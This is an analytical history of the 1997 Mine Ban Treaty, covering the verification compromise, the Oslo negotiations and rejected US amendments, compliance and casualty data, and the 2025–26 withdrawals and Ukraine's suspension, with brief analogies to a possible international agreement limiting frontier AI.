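Supporters of strong verification worried that states would sign the treaty and then ignore it. Uruguay warned that the treaty could become merely an expression of good intentions. The chairman at Bonn reminded delegates that the General Assembly had called for an "effective" agreement. Some governments felt that giving up mines would seriously affect their security, and they did not want to rely on a neighbour's promise.

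On the other side, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland argued that detailed verification was unnecessary and might deter states from joining. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, said that Central American countries were eager to share information because they wanted help with clearance, and that this was a better basis for a treaty than trying to "catch" violators. The ICRC favoured as much verification as governments would accept, including independent investigation of credible reports of mine use. But it did not want the issue to hold up the ban, and noted that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no verification.

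According to Rutherford's *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (1999), the core group and the campaigners wanted as many members as possible to offset the great powers' opposition, and inspections would have deterred some governments from joining. Some people involved also doubted that officials could run a verification system in the remote places where many mine accidents happen.

The Bonn meeting ended without agreement, but the chairman's summary mentioned exchanges of information and possible fact-finding missions. These two ideas became the basis of the compromise. Each member must send the UN Secretary-General a detailed report within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and update the report every year. The reports cover stockpiles, mined areas and any mines kept for training, among other things.

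If one member suspects another of a violation, it can ask for an explanation through the Secretary-General. The accused government has 28 days to reply. If the matter remains unresolved, a meeting of the members can vote by majority to send up to nine experts to investigate, so no single member, including the accused one, can block the mission. The ICBL set up its own check, Landmine Monitor, a network of researchers that published its first report on governments' conduct in 1999.

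Light checking was reasonable for landmines because a state that secretly keeps some gains little over its neighbours. Rutherford points out that an undetected violation of a nuclear weapons ban, by contrast, could threaten another country's security. A ban on superintelligence would have the same problem, because one secret violation could defeat its purpose.

### How much the campaign caused

The best evidence for the campaign's influence is that governments had long ignored the problem. Soviet forces laid huge numbers of mines in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and the warring parties in Cambodia did the same, with little international response. Rutherford argues that governments took up the issue in the 1990s because campaigners brought it to their attention.

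The end of the Cold War helped the campaign by opening mined areas to aid workers and making it easier for small states to disagree with the great powers. According to a Canadian official, it also left arms control diplomats with little else on their agenda. But governments were slower to take up other causes, such as child soldiers, under the same conditions.

It is harder to say why governments signed, and Rutherford admits that any answer crediting the campaign is "hypothetical". Realist scholars, who explain what states do by their security interests, would say that governments gave up mines where they did not need them. The regional pattern supports this. By March 1999, 12 of the 17 states in the Middle East and North Africa had not signed, compared with two of the 35 in the Americas. Public opinion was evidently not enough by itself. In a 1996 Gallup poll, 83 per cent of Russians and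 82 per cent of Indians wanted their country to sign a ban, but neither government did.

Realism explains less about why mines became an issue, or why eight of the 12 largest producers and exporters of the previous 30 years stopped making them. Probably the campaign made it embarrassing to refuse a ban, and governments gave in where losing mines would do little to weaken their militaries.

Governments deserve credit for the timetable. Critics accused Canada of letting unelected groups run its foreign policy, but Cameron finds little evidence that the campaign pushed Axworthy into setting the deadline, which surprised most campaigners too.

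Princess Diana's part is easy to exaggerate. She visited Angola with the British Red Cross in January 1997 and called for a ban, and an official in Britain's Conservative government called her a "loose cannon". Rutherford credits her and the British charities with helping to change Britain's policy, but the Labour Party, which took office in May, had already promised a ban in its election campaign. She more plausibly influenced the new government's later decision to drop its plan to keep using mines in exceptional circumstances. She died on 31 August, the day before the Oslo conference opened, and the press coverage put more pressure on the delegates, although the Brussels Declaration already had all its signatures by then.

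The Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, in October 1997, about three weeks after the Oslo conference had adopted the treaty. A campaigner from Human Rights Watch recalled that campaigners were suddenly meeting ministers and heads of state instead of junior embassy staff. The same campaigner measured the prize's effect by comparing the 89 states that adopted the text at Oslo with the 122 that signed it in December, a difference of 33. The increase is only 25 if measured from the 97 states that had signed the Brussels Declaration.

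## The Oslo conference of September 1997 and the American proposals

When the Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997, the governments there had a complete draft treaty and up to three weeks to finish it. Norway had drafted the rules of procedure and announced them at the end of the Brussels meeting. Only governments that had endorsed the Brussels Declaration, and with it the aim of a total ban, could vote. If they failed to reach consensus, two-thirds of them could decide the question.

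Norway copied the majority voting rule from the negotiations on the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which protect the victims of war. The rule was familiar in humanitarian law, though unusual for a disarmament conference. The participants adopted the conference's rules by consensus on the first day, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997).

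### Who could vote, and what a vote could change

Ninety governments took part in full and another 32 sent observers, according to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), a detailed account of the conference for the Acronym Institute. Russia, India, Pakistan and Turkey were among the observers, and China did not attend.

Any government could get a vote by endorsing the declaration, even at the last moment. The United States had refused to sign it in June, and had said since January that it would pursue a ban only through the Conference on Disarmament. On 18 August it changed its position, and two weeks later it joined the Oslo conference as a full participant.

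Any government that said it wanted a total ban could vote at the conference, even if it did not accept the draft. Australia, Japan, Kuwait, Spain and Venezuela had votes, although most of them wanted exceptions or delays and none had committed to signing by the time the conference closed. Russia complained in its closing statement that the treaty ignored the "legitimate interests" of states that were not full participants. The treaty did ignore those interests, but these states had chosen not to endorse a ban, and a conference called to write one had little reason to let them vote against it.

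A government could still endorse the declaration and then try to weaken the treaty from inside. The voting rule addressed this risk. Leklem reported before the conference, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, that any change to the draft needed the support of two-thirds of the participating delegations. If all 90 voted, an amendment needed 60 votes, so 31 governments could defeat it.

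Velin writes that the African states formed a large enough bloc to keep concessions to the United States from winning a two-thirds majority. Her list of participants includes 26 of them, so they would have needed a few allies, which they certainly had. The voting rule in Oslo let a group of governments that wanted the ban prevent others from weakening it, whereas in Geneva a single government could have blocked the ban.

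The voting rule was safe for the treaty only because of the membership rule. If 31 opponents of a ban had been voting in Oslo, they could have blocked the whole text.

The participants never voted. A government that knew it would lose a vote had little to gain from demanding one. Jakob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, presided over the conference and divided the work between the plenary, a committee of all the delegations and smaller groups led by "Friends of the Chair". These chairs judged where most of the delegations stood. One participant told Velin that they did not have to ask "where the consensus lies".

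### What the United States asked for

American officials had presented their position to about 40 governments before the conference, and the State Department thought the meetings had gone fairly well. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Join Talks to End Use of Land Mines* reported that the administration had dropped one large demand, a general exception for "smart" mines. It still wanted several changes. Holly Burkhalter, who coordinated the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, later wrote for the Institute for Policy Studies that American officials had presented their amendments as a package and would sign only if all of it was accepted.

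The best-known amendment made an exception for Korea without naming it. It covered activities in support of "a United Nations command or its successor" where such a command had concluded a military armistice. The White House had already made its military case about the defence of Seoul. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, added that American troops were in Korea under United Nations authority and were keeping the peace there on the world's behalf.

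Delegates discussed the Korean exception at great length, both inside and outside the conference hall. Granting it was difficult because many countries have a dangerous border, and an exception for one would have encouraged the others to ask for their own. Venezuela already wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security and territory were under serious threat. Maslen and Herby describe a very similar proposal, from an unnamed state, for a "temporary arrangement" in exceptional circumstances. The other participants firmly rejected it because they thought any such exception would undermine the entire treaty. They also rejected the Korean exception, and the United States replaced it with a request for more time.

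The second amendment would have protected American weapons that scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. The anti-personnel mines stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines by hand. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (1997), American forces had used one such system, Gator, to protect their flanks in the Gulf War. The mines self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if that fails, the battery soon runs down. Of 32,000 anti-personnel mines tested, only one had missed its set time, by an hour.

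The administration felt the draft treated the United States unfairly. The draft allowed the anti-handling devices that other countries used to protect their anti-tank mines, but banned the separate small mines that the United States used for the same purpose. American negotiators asked for an exception in the definition of an anti-personnel mine. They also tried to widen the definition of an anti-handling device to include devices placed "near" an anti-tank mine as well as those attached to it.

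Nobody could say how near the small mines had to be to count as anti-handling devices. One negotiator told Velin that calling them that was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". An anti-handling device explodes when somebody interferes with the mine it protects, whereas an anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody walks by. Human Rights Watch's *Clinton's Landmine Legacy* (2000) notes that the Pentagon itself had classified the small mines as anti-personnel mines when it acquired them, and that its manuals continued to call them that.

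The conference rejected both versions, so the treaty ruled out three American anti-tank systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. If the test results carried over to the battlefield, these systems were probably less dangerous to civilians after a war than some of the anti-tank mines that the treaty allowed. But with an exemption, poorer countries would have given up their cheap mines while the richest army kept its expensive ones, and campaigners thought this would weaken the rule for everyone. A government could similarly argue that its own AI companies should be exempt from a treaty because they are more careful than the rest.

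A less prominent American amendment concerned mines that one country stored in another. The draft required each member to destroy the stockpiles on its territory, and the United States wanted an exception for mines that the member did not own or possess. It kept mines in several countries that later joined the treaty, and without the exception those allies might have had to ask it to remove them.

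The participants rejected this too, though the final wording left some room for argument. A member must destroy the mines it owns or possesses, and any others "under its jurisdiction or control". An ally could argue that mines on an American base were under neither its jurisdiction nor its control. In 2000 Human Rights Watch found that the United States still had mines stockpiled in several member states. Members also disagreed about whether the ban on transfers stopped the United States from moving its mines across their territory, which mattered particularly within NATO.

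The American request for more time had two versions. The first would have kept the treaty from taking effect until a majority of the countries that made and used mines had ratified it. This would have let governments outside the negotiations, such as Russia and China, delay the treaty for everyone. The second would have let a member put off some of its obligations for nine years, until 2006, while the Pentagon looked for alternatives.

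The Spokesman-Review calculated that the second version could delay compliance by as much as 19 years, because the treaty already allowed ten years to phase out mines. That figure is right for clearing mines already in the ground, such as those in Korea. But the ten years did not apply to the ban on using mines, so the delay for new use would have been nine years.

This amendment had the best chance of being adopted. Japan also wanted a grace period, and delegates considered a general one that any member could use. According to Maslen and Herby, the delegates dropped the idea because the United States did not think the provision, as it stood, was enough to let it join early. After that, other delegations had little reason to weaken the treaty for everybody.

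The United States also wanted members to be able to leave the treaty if they were attacked. *US scuppers global landmine ban* (Joyce and Black, 1997) lists this among the three opt-outs the United States sought. A country under invasion may want its mines back more than at any other time, and supporters of the ban opposed the proposal for that very reason. Some governments wanted no right of withdrawal at all, because members might use it in wartime, when the treaty mattered most.

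The United States had asked for a right to withdraw in wartime. Austria's first draft had been close to the American position, allowing withdrawal on 90 days' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered a state's supreme interests. Mexico suggested following one of the 1977 protocols instead, under which a state at war cannot leave until the war is over. After long negotiations, the conference agreed on six months' notice. If the departing state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains a party until the conflict is over, even if another country attacked it.

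Burkhalter's list also includes the right to join with reservations, which are statements exempting a state from parts of a treaty. Austria's first draft had included an article forbidding them. In Oslo several governments tried to delete that article or to make an exception for periods of armed conflict, but the conference kept it unchanged.

The treaty moved towards the American position only on verification. The administration wanted fuller exchanges of information and stronger provisions for fact-finding missions. Germany, Australia and Japan also wanted more checking, and the final text included both measures. They made the treaty slightly more demanding, so unlike the other American amendments, they did not threaten its purpose.

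### The last three days

The plenary met at noon on Tuesday 16 September. The American delegation asked for a 24-hour suspension so that it could look for support, and the other delegations agreed. Velin reports that Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton late at night about a possible compromise, in which the United States would give up every demand except a long deferral. The ICBL and the governments most committed to the ban denounced this compromise.

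When the plenary met again on Wednesday, Eric Newsom, the head of the American delegation, said he had not found enough support for the nine-year delay in Korea or for exempting certain types of mine, according to RFE/RL (1997). The conference then agreed on the text. A few hours later in Washington, Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

Clinton said that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed their position three times to try to reach an agreement, but close observers told Velin that the American position had not really changed in a year and a half. Both accounts are partly right. The administration had made real concessions by dropping its general demand for smart mines and then the geographic exception for Korea. But it still insisted on keeping mines in Korea until it had a replacement, and on keeping its mixed systems.

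The United States and the conference were not very close to a deal. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American demands, and more governments might have accepted a delay than any other change. But Clinton named two conditions for signing, a transition period and an exemption for American anti-tank systems, and delegates had shown no sign of accepting the exemption. An American campaigner told The Spokesman-Review that the administration had never offered anything acceptable and probably knew it. That seems too harsh, given how much the administration had argued with its own military, but it joined the process two weeks before the final conference and so had very little time to persuade anyone.

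Delegates also doubted that concessions would bring in anyone except the United States. In the corridors they said that Russia and China would not sign an unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, and that even a much weaker treaty would not attract them. The campaigners had hoped that an American signature would put pressure on the others. Neither side could test its theory, but it seems unlikely that Russia or China would have given up mines because the United States had obtained permission to keep some.

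Later events suggest that the nine-year delay might have achieved little. Clinton ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives to antipersonnel mines for use outside Korea by 2003 and in Korea by 2006, the date his negotiators had sought in Oslo. The United States did not join by 2006 and has not joined since. A treaty obligation might have made the Pentagon try harder, but by accepting the delay, the other governments would have weakened their treaty in return for a promise about a weapon that did not yet exist.

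Selebi was patient with the Americans and gave them their extra day, but did not let them reopen the text. He was irritated by how much the press wrote about Washington, and complained that CNN treated the world "as if it has one capital". Afterwards he said that a good treaty had mattered more to him than numbers, and predicted that the United States would join in a few years. Maslen and Herby, who attended the conference, credit his skill and determination with finishing it before its three weeks were up.

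### From the Austrian draft to the final text

Most of the press coverage was about the American proposals, but delegates submitted at least 57 amendments in Oslo, many of them about ordinary problems of carrying out a ban. Over ten months, the treaty's deadlines became more lenient and its ban became stricter.

| Provision | First Austrian draft, November 1996 | Adopted text, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|
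| Definition of an anti-personnel mine | "Primarily designed" to be exploded by a person | "Designed" to be exploded by a person |
| Destroying stockpiles | One year, with a possible extra year | Four years |
| Clearing mined land | Five years, with a possible extra two | Ten years, with renewable extensions of up to ten |
| Reservations | None | None |
| Entry into force | Six months after 40 ratifications | About six months after 40 ratifications |
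| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice, in extraordinary circumstances | Six months' notice, or the end of any armed conflict if later |

Austria had removed the word "primarily" from the draft definition of an anti-personnel mine in March, and the Oslo conference left it out. Sweden and Britain had worried in Brussels that the treaty would now define a mine differently from the CCW, and might have tried to restore it. Australia proposed an exemption for mines that could harm only combatants. The proposal failed at least partly because nobody believed that such a mine existed or was in development. Another Australian initiative led the conference to accept that the ban covers improvised explosives that work like anti-personnel mines.

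Delegates refined the definition of an anti-handling device, specifying at Britain's suggestion that it goes off when somebody tampers with the mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it. Several governments took this to mean that a mine counts as anti-personnel if its anti-handling device is so sensitive that an innocent touch sets it off. Burkhalter pointed out in 2000 that members had still not agreed on which devices made a mine anti-personnel.

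The four-year deadline for destroying stockpiles was a compromise. The draft that reached Oslo allowed three years, and Chile, Spain and Finland (an observer) wanted much longer. Members may keep some mines to train people in clearance, but only "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Italy had asked for a precise limit, and the ICBL objected strongly when the conference did not set one. Several governments said they understood the phrase to mean one or two thousand mines, while Germany understood it to mean "thousands, not tens of thousands".

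The deadline for clearing mines was the hardest to set. The Arms Control Association reported that Mozambique might have as many as three million mines and had removed 30,000 in the previous five years. At that pace, clearing the rest would take about 500 years. Even if the estimate was far too high, as many were at the time, a strict deadline would have put the most heavily mined countries in breach of the treaty almost whatever they did. But the ICRC thought that a promise to clear mines "as soon as possible" would remove the urgency.

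To solve this, Austria's second draft set a ten-year deadline for clearing minefields and none for mines scattered elsewhere, but delegates found the two hard to tell apart. The ICRC proposed keeping the ten years and letting members apply for more time, and the conference adopted this for all mined land. A state that wants an extension has to explain why it needs one, and the other members decide by majority vote. Britain had asked for an exception for land of little economic value, with the Falkland Islands in mind, and according to one of Velin's sources, Argentina remarked that it could clear the islands for Britain.

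Governments also disagreed about how many ratifications the treaty should need. The ICRC pointed out that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had taken effect after two, and argued that even a few members would do some good and encourage others to join. Governments that thought giving up mines would seriously risk their security wanted more than 40. The conference kept Austria's figure and adopted a Belgian suggestion to let states declare, when they ratified, that they would apply the main prohibitions immediately.

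The last dispute was over whether the preamble should mention the Conference on Disarmament. France, Germany and the United States wanted it to, and France wanted to present the ban as a complement to the Conference's work. Mexico and Ireland thought the treaty was complete without the mention. Delegates settled this by listing the Conference among several forums where the treaty's members should promote the ban.

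### Adoption and signing

On 18 September the conference formally adopted the treaty, and Selebi handed the text to Norway's foreign minister. Guesses about how many governments would sign it in December ranged from 70 to more than 100.

The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December. Axworthy signed for Canada that morning, and Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified at the same event. Chrétien promised $100 million over five years to help carry out the treaty, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Pledges $100 Million to Implement Global Ban on Anti-personnel Landmines* (1997).

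Sources differ by one on how many governments signed in Ottawa. Maslen and Herby, writing the following year, give 121. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Commemorating the 20th Anniversary of the Negotiation, Adoption and Signing* (2017) and Kirkey's *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process* give 122. The difference may be a government that signed in New York, where the treaty remained open from 5 December, since the Cambodian Mine Action Centre gives 122 as the total for all of December. But the Implementation Support Unit places all 122 signings in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, and 122 is the more common figure for Ottawa.

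Either number was well above the 90 governments that had negotiated in Oslo. The refusal to compromise had kept the United States out of the treaty, but it did not drive away the other governments that had wanted a softer text. Japan's foreign minister, Keizo Obuchi, said the day after the treaty's adoption that it made no sense to pay for clearing mines in Cambodia while rejecting the ban. By mid-2000, Japan, Spain and Venezuela had all signed, and so had every member of NATO except the United States and Turkey.

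## What the Mine Ban Treaty has achieved and who has left it

The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999 and kept gaining members for a quarter of a century. ICBL-CMC's annual survey, *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), counted 166 members in November 2025, including the Marshall Islands, which had ratified that March, 27 years after signing, and Tonga, which had joined in June. Since then, Lebanon has joined and five European members have left. That brings the total to 162, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and leaves 35 states outside.

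### Stockpiles, factories and minefields

The destruction of stockpiles is the treaty's clearest success. Ninety-four members have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. Armies would probably have scrapped some of these anyway as the mines aged, but the CCW would have let them keep or replace most types.

A few members have not complied. Greece should have destroyed its stockpile by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, and as of late 2025 both still had mines. Greece began sending its mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, then paused. Others have kept large numbers of mines under the treaty's allowance for training. At the Oslo negotiations, several governments understood this allowance to mean one or two thousand mines, but ICBL-CMC found that Bangladesh and Finland each kept more than 12,000, and that another 21 members each kept more than 1,000.

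Mine production has shrunk to a small group of countries outside the treaty. Eight of the 12 largest producers and exporters had stopped by about the time the treaty took effect. In 2025 ICBL-CMC listed 12 governments as producers, including China and Russia, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight were on the list because they had not promised to stop for good.

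Governments now rarely trade mines openly. The main exceptions in the 2025 survey were two American transfers to Ukraine and some Iranian mines advertised for export. The treaty did not cause all of the decline, since the United States stopped exporting mines in October 1992, about five years before governments signed it.

Clearance has gone more slowly. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that 99 states had mined land in 1999 and 57 in 2024, and that 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in early 2026. Counts of mined states are rough. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) summarises a June 2026 report in which the UN human rights office counted 58 contaminated states and territories. The Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) gives at least 65, but it includes places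 where mines are only suspected, which may explain the higher figure.

Figures for land made safe should also be read with care. Members released 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, but 80 per cent of that came from non-technical survey, in which staff check records and question residents without searching the ground. Survey is much quicker than removing mines, but it is still useful because it lets farmers use fields they wrongly believed were mined. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

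Members can ask to extend the ten-year deadline for clearing mines, and many have. In 2014 members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five countries finished in that time. Of the 32 members that still had deadlines in 2025, 26 had been clearing mines for 20 years or more, and 14 asked for extensions that year. The extensions have kept heavily mined countries in the treaty, as the Oslo conference intended, but they also let a government take decades without breaking any rule.

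The procedure for suspected violations had a serious test in July 2025, when Thai soldiers stepped on mines near the disputed border with Cambodia. One blast, on 23 July, came just before four days of fighting between the two countries. Thailand accused Cambodia, also a treaty member, of laying the mines recently. It asked for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and Cambodia, which denies the accusation, replied in October. A mine expert based in Britain thought the mines in Thai and Reuters images had been in the ground for a few months at most. The question of who laid them was still open more than a year later, when Landmine Monitor 2026 reported evidence of new mine use in the area but did not say who was responsible.

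### Why casualty counts say little about the treaty

Landmine Monitor 2026 counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025. This count is not comparable with the usual 1990s estimate of 26,000 a year, because the estimate was of all victims, recorded or not, while the count covers only people whom researchers could document.

The Monitor's own earlier counts are a better guide. Common Dreams puts their total for 1999 to 2024 at 165,724 casualties, or about 6,400 a year. The yearly count fell to about 3,500 in 2013 and has roughly doubled since. For 2025, *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports at least 1,955 deaths and 4,930 injuries. The 2025 total was ten per cent higher than the one for 2024 and the highest since 2020, so by this measure 2025 was slightly worse than an average year under the treaty. About 84 per cent of the 2025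 casualties were civilians.

The count also includes people hurt by weapons the treaty doesn't cover, such as anti-vehicle mines, unexploded shells and leftover cluster munitions. Of the 6,279 casualties recorded for 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, and improvised mines that victims set off caused 2,077. The figure for factory-made mines is the closest to what the treaty's drafters had in mind, and it tripled between 2020 and 2024.

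Casualty counts depend heavily on how many victims researchers can find. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties for Myanmar in 2025. By November the figure had risen to 1,891.

Half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty. In Myanmar both the army and its opponents lay mines widely. In Syria casualties rose by more than 50 per cent as people went home after the fall of the Assad government, often to land that soldiers had mined years before. These casualties do not show that the treaty failed among its members, nor did the low count in 2013 show that it had worked. Nobody knows how many mines armies would have laid without the treaty, so nobody can measure its effect. The 55 million destroyed mines are better evidence than casualty counts, although many of them might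 never have left warehouses.

### The states that never joined

Supporters of the treaty say that it also changed the behaviour of governments that refused to sign. Global Rift writes that the treaty made anti-personnel mines shameful, and that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using them.

The United States is the best evidence for this. In the three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, American forces used almost no anti-personnel mines, despite long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. But another explanation is that in those wars the Americans controlled the air and were mostly attacking or hunting insurgents, so they had little need for minefields.

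American policy has also changed with the president. In 2014 Barack Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. Biden's policy also ruled out exports and, outside Korea, helping anyone with "any activity that would be prohibited by the Ottawa Convention". The United States was now using the treaty as the standard for its policy without joining it. But in November 2024 Biden's administration announced that it was sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty, and in December it announced a second transfer. It had kept to its 2022 policy for less than two and a half years before departing from it to supply an ally that badly needed the weapon.

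The United States has also paid for much of the treaty's humanitarian work. It was the largest national donor to mine action before Trump cut foreign aid in 2025, according to Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges*.

China remains on the list of producers but does not appear to be making anti-personnel mines, and ICBL-CMC does not list it among recent users. But China has fought no large war since the treaty took effect, so its restraint is weak evidence of the treaty's influence.

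Russia is the clearest evidence against it. Its forces laid mines in Chechnya when the treaty was new, and they have used them extensively in Ukraine since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia began using them there in 2014. Almost a quarter of Ukraine may now be contaminated by mines and unexploded ordnance, according to Global Rift. Russia used to abstain in the UN General Assembly's annual vote on a resolution supporting the treaty. In 2024 it cast the only vote against, with 173 countries in favour and 14 abstaining.

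Apart from Ukraine, Landmine Monitor 2026 found new mine use by the forces of only four states: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the Monitor's first report in 1999. The 2026 report found no new use by the other 31 states outside the treaty, but most of them were not fighting a war.

The treaty probably made mines more embarrassing for governments that cared what its members thought, most importantly the United States. It did not restrain Russia, which had a long front to hold and little goodwill to lose.

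### Five departures

No member had left the treaty before the five European states did. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his government would prepare to leave too.

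The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Under the six-month rule, the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland had said they would start making mines after leaving. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that Poland and Finland planned to produce millions of mines.

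All five governments had been willing members. They went to meetings regularly, voted for the annual UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines. In October 2024, less than six months before its prime minister's announcement, Finland joined the other Nordic countries in a statement reaffirming their commitment to the treaty.

Some of the departing countries' armed forces had recently advised that they could do without mines. Latvia's military reviewed the question in January 2024 and opposed withdrawal. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines did little against mechanised infantry, that more effective weapons were available, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many soldiers. In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's forces, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that his country did not currently need to leave the treaty. Finland's military had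 said in 2022 that it did not regard mines as a critical capability.

The governments may have considered this advice and still decided to leave. An army that can manage without a weapon can still be slightly better off with it, and ministers who fear an invasion may want every option. The war in Ukraine had also weakened the old argument that mines hardly matter, because Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". But in public the five governments mostly argued that they needed flexibility, and they gave little evidence that anti-personnel mines in particular would make a large difference.

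The treaty does not allow a state to leave during a war. This rule was meant to keep members bound in wartime, but it gave these five states a reason to leave early, because a government that expects to want mines in a future war cannot safely wait for it to start. Finland's prime minister said that his country faced no immediate military threat, but if it had waited for one, it might have been too late to leave.

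At least 22 other members expressed concern, as did the African Group at the treaty's June 2025 meetings, but ICBL-CMC called the public reaction "relatively muted". Nearly 30 years after his challenge in Ottawa, Axworthy signed a joint appeal asking the five countries to reconsider.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports that Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, and that military analysts thought this could help slow Russian advances. On 18 July, Ukraine told the UN it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty instead. According to an explanatory note to the Ukrainian legislation, the suspension would last until the war with Russia ended.

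Ukraine bases its legal argument on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw from or suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. When Ukraine signed the Mine Ban Treaty, it relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against it. Russia broke that promise, and Ukraine argues that this changed the circumstances in which it agreed to give up mines.

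ICBL-CMC, drawing on an analysis by Human Rights Watch, rejects this. The treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and prevents a member from leaving during a war. That last rule would be pointless if a member could suspend the treaty during a war. Article 62 is meant for changes that the parties did not foresee, and the parties to a treaty about weapons plainly foresaw war. Ukraine may not have expected an invasion on this scale, but it had accepted rules that made no exception for victims of aggression.

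ICBL-CMC also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention prevents a state from using Article 62 during armed conflict. This argument is weaker because, under Article 73, the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which seems to leave the matter to other law without settling it against Ukraine. The objections based on the Mine Ban Treaty itself are strong enough without this argument. According to Global Rift, Canada and the UN also say that the treaty does not permit suspension.

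Ukraine also appears to have broken the treaty's central rule. In its 2025 edition, the Monitor found growing signs that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, but could not determine how many. Its 2026 edition also found Ukrainian use. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls Ukraine's mine use and its attempted suspension of the treaty grave breaches.

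The other members can do little about it. The treaty contains no penalties, and many members support Ukraine in the war. Ukraine received $252 million for mine action in 2024, a third of all international funding, and cutting that off would mainly hurt the civilians who live near the mines.

### Did the treaty bind only states that felt safe?

The events of 2025 support a harsh reading of the treaty's record, in which governments gave up a weapon they did not expect to need and the treaty did little to stop them taking it back once they felt less safe. The five countries that left all border Russia or its ally Belarus. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed much less likely, and Finland had attended the Oslo conference only as an observer. South Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan, which have long had reason to fear their neighbours, never joined.

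Still, 161 of the 166 members have stayed, including some that face security threats. Norway has kept the ban although it also borders Russia. Armed groups have recently laid mines in Colombia, Mali, Nigeria and at least seven other member states, but those states have not left. Lebanon joined in 2026 despite what Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called grave security threats. Türk has urged the five that withdrew to rejoin.

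Both readings fit the numbers, because most members have never faced the choice that Finland did. The number that stayed is therefore weak evidence of how firmly the treaty would hold them under threat. Colombia and Mali have stayed while fighting insurgents, but minefields are of limited use against insurgents. Norway, which also stayed, is a better counterexample, although its border with Russia is short and in the far north, while Finland's is very long. The treaty had only a weak hold on members that feared a Russian land invasion.

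That weakness was tolerable for a ban on mines, because Poland's decision to make them does not endanger a farmer in Mozambique, and the mines that other members destroyed are still gone. An agreement to hold back frontier AI would need to keep its members when they most feared a rival, and the Mine Ban Treaty has been least successful at keeping governments in that position.

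## Two later treaties made the same way

Governments have used the Ottawa Process method twice more, to ban cluster munitions in 2006–08 and nuclear weapons in 2016–17. Both efforts produced a treaty, so the Mine Ban Treaty's success in 1997 was not just luck. But each later treaty has fewer members than the one before it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

### How Norway repeated Canada's move

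A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in flight and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode on landing and stay in the ground like mines. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover them because they are designed to explode on impact rather than when a person comes near.

Laos has the worst contamination from cluster munitions. American aircraft dropped about 270 million submunitions there between 1964 and 1973, and an estimated 80 million did not explode, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026). The national clearance organisation has cleared a little over two million explosive items of all kinds since 1996. At that pace, clearing the submunitions alone would take more than a thousand years.

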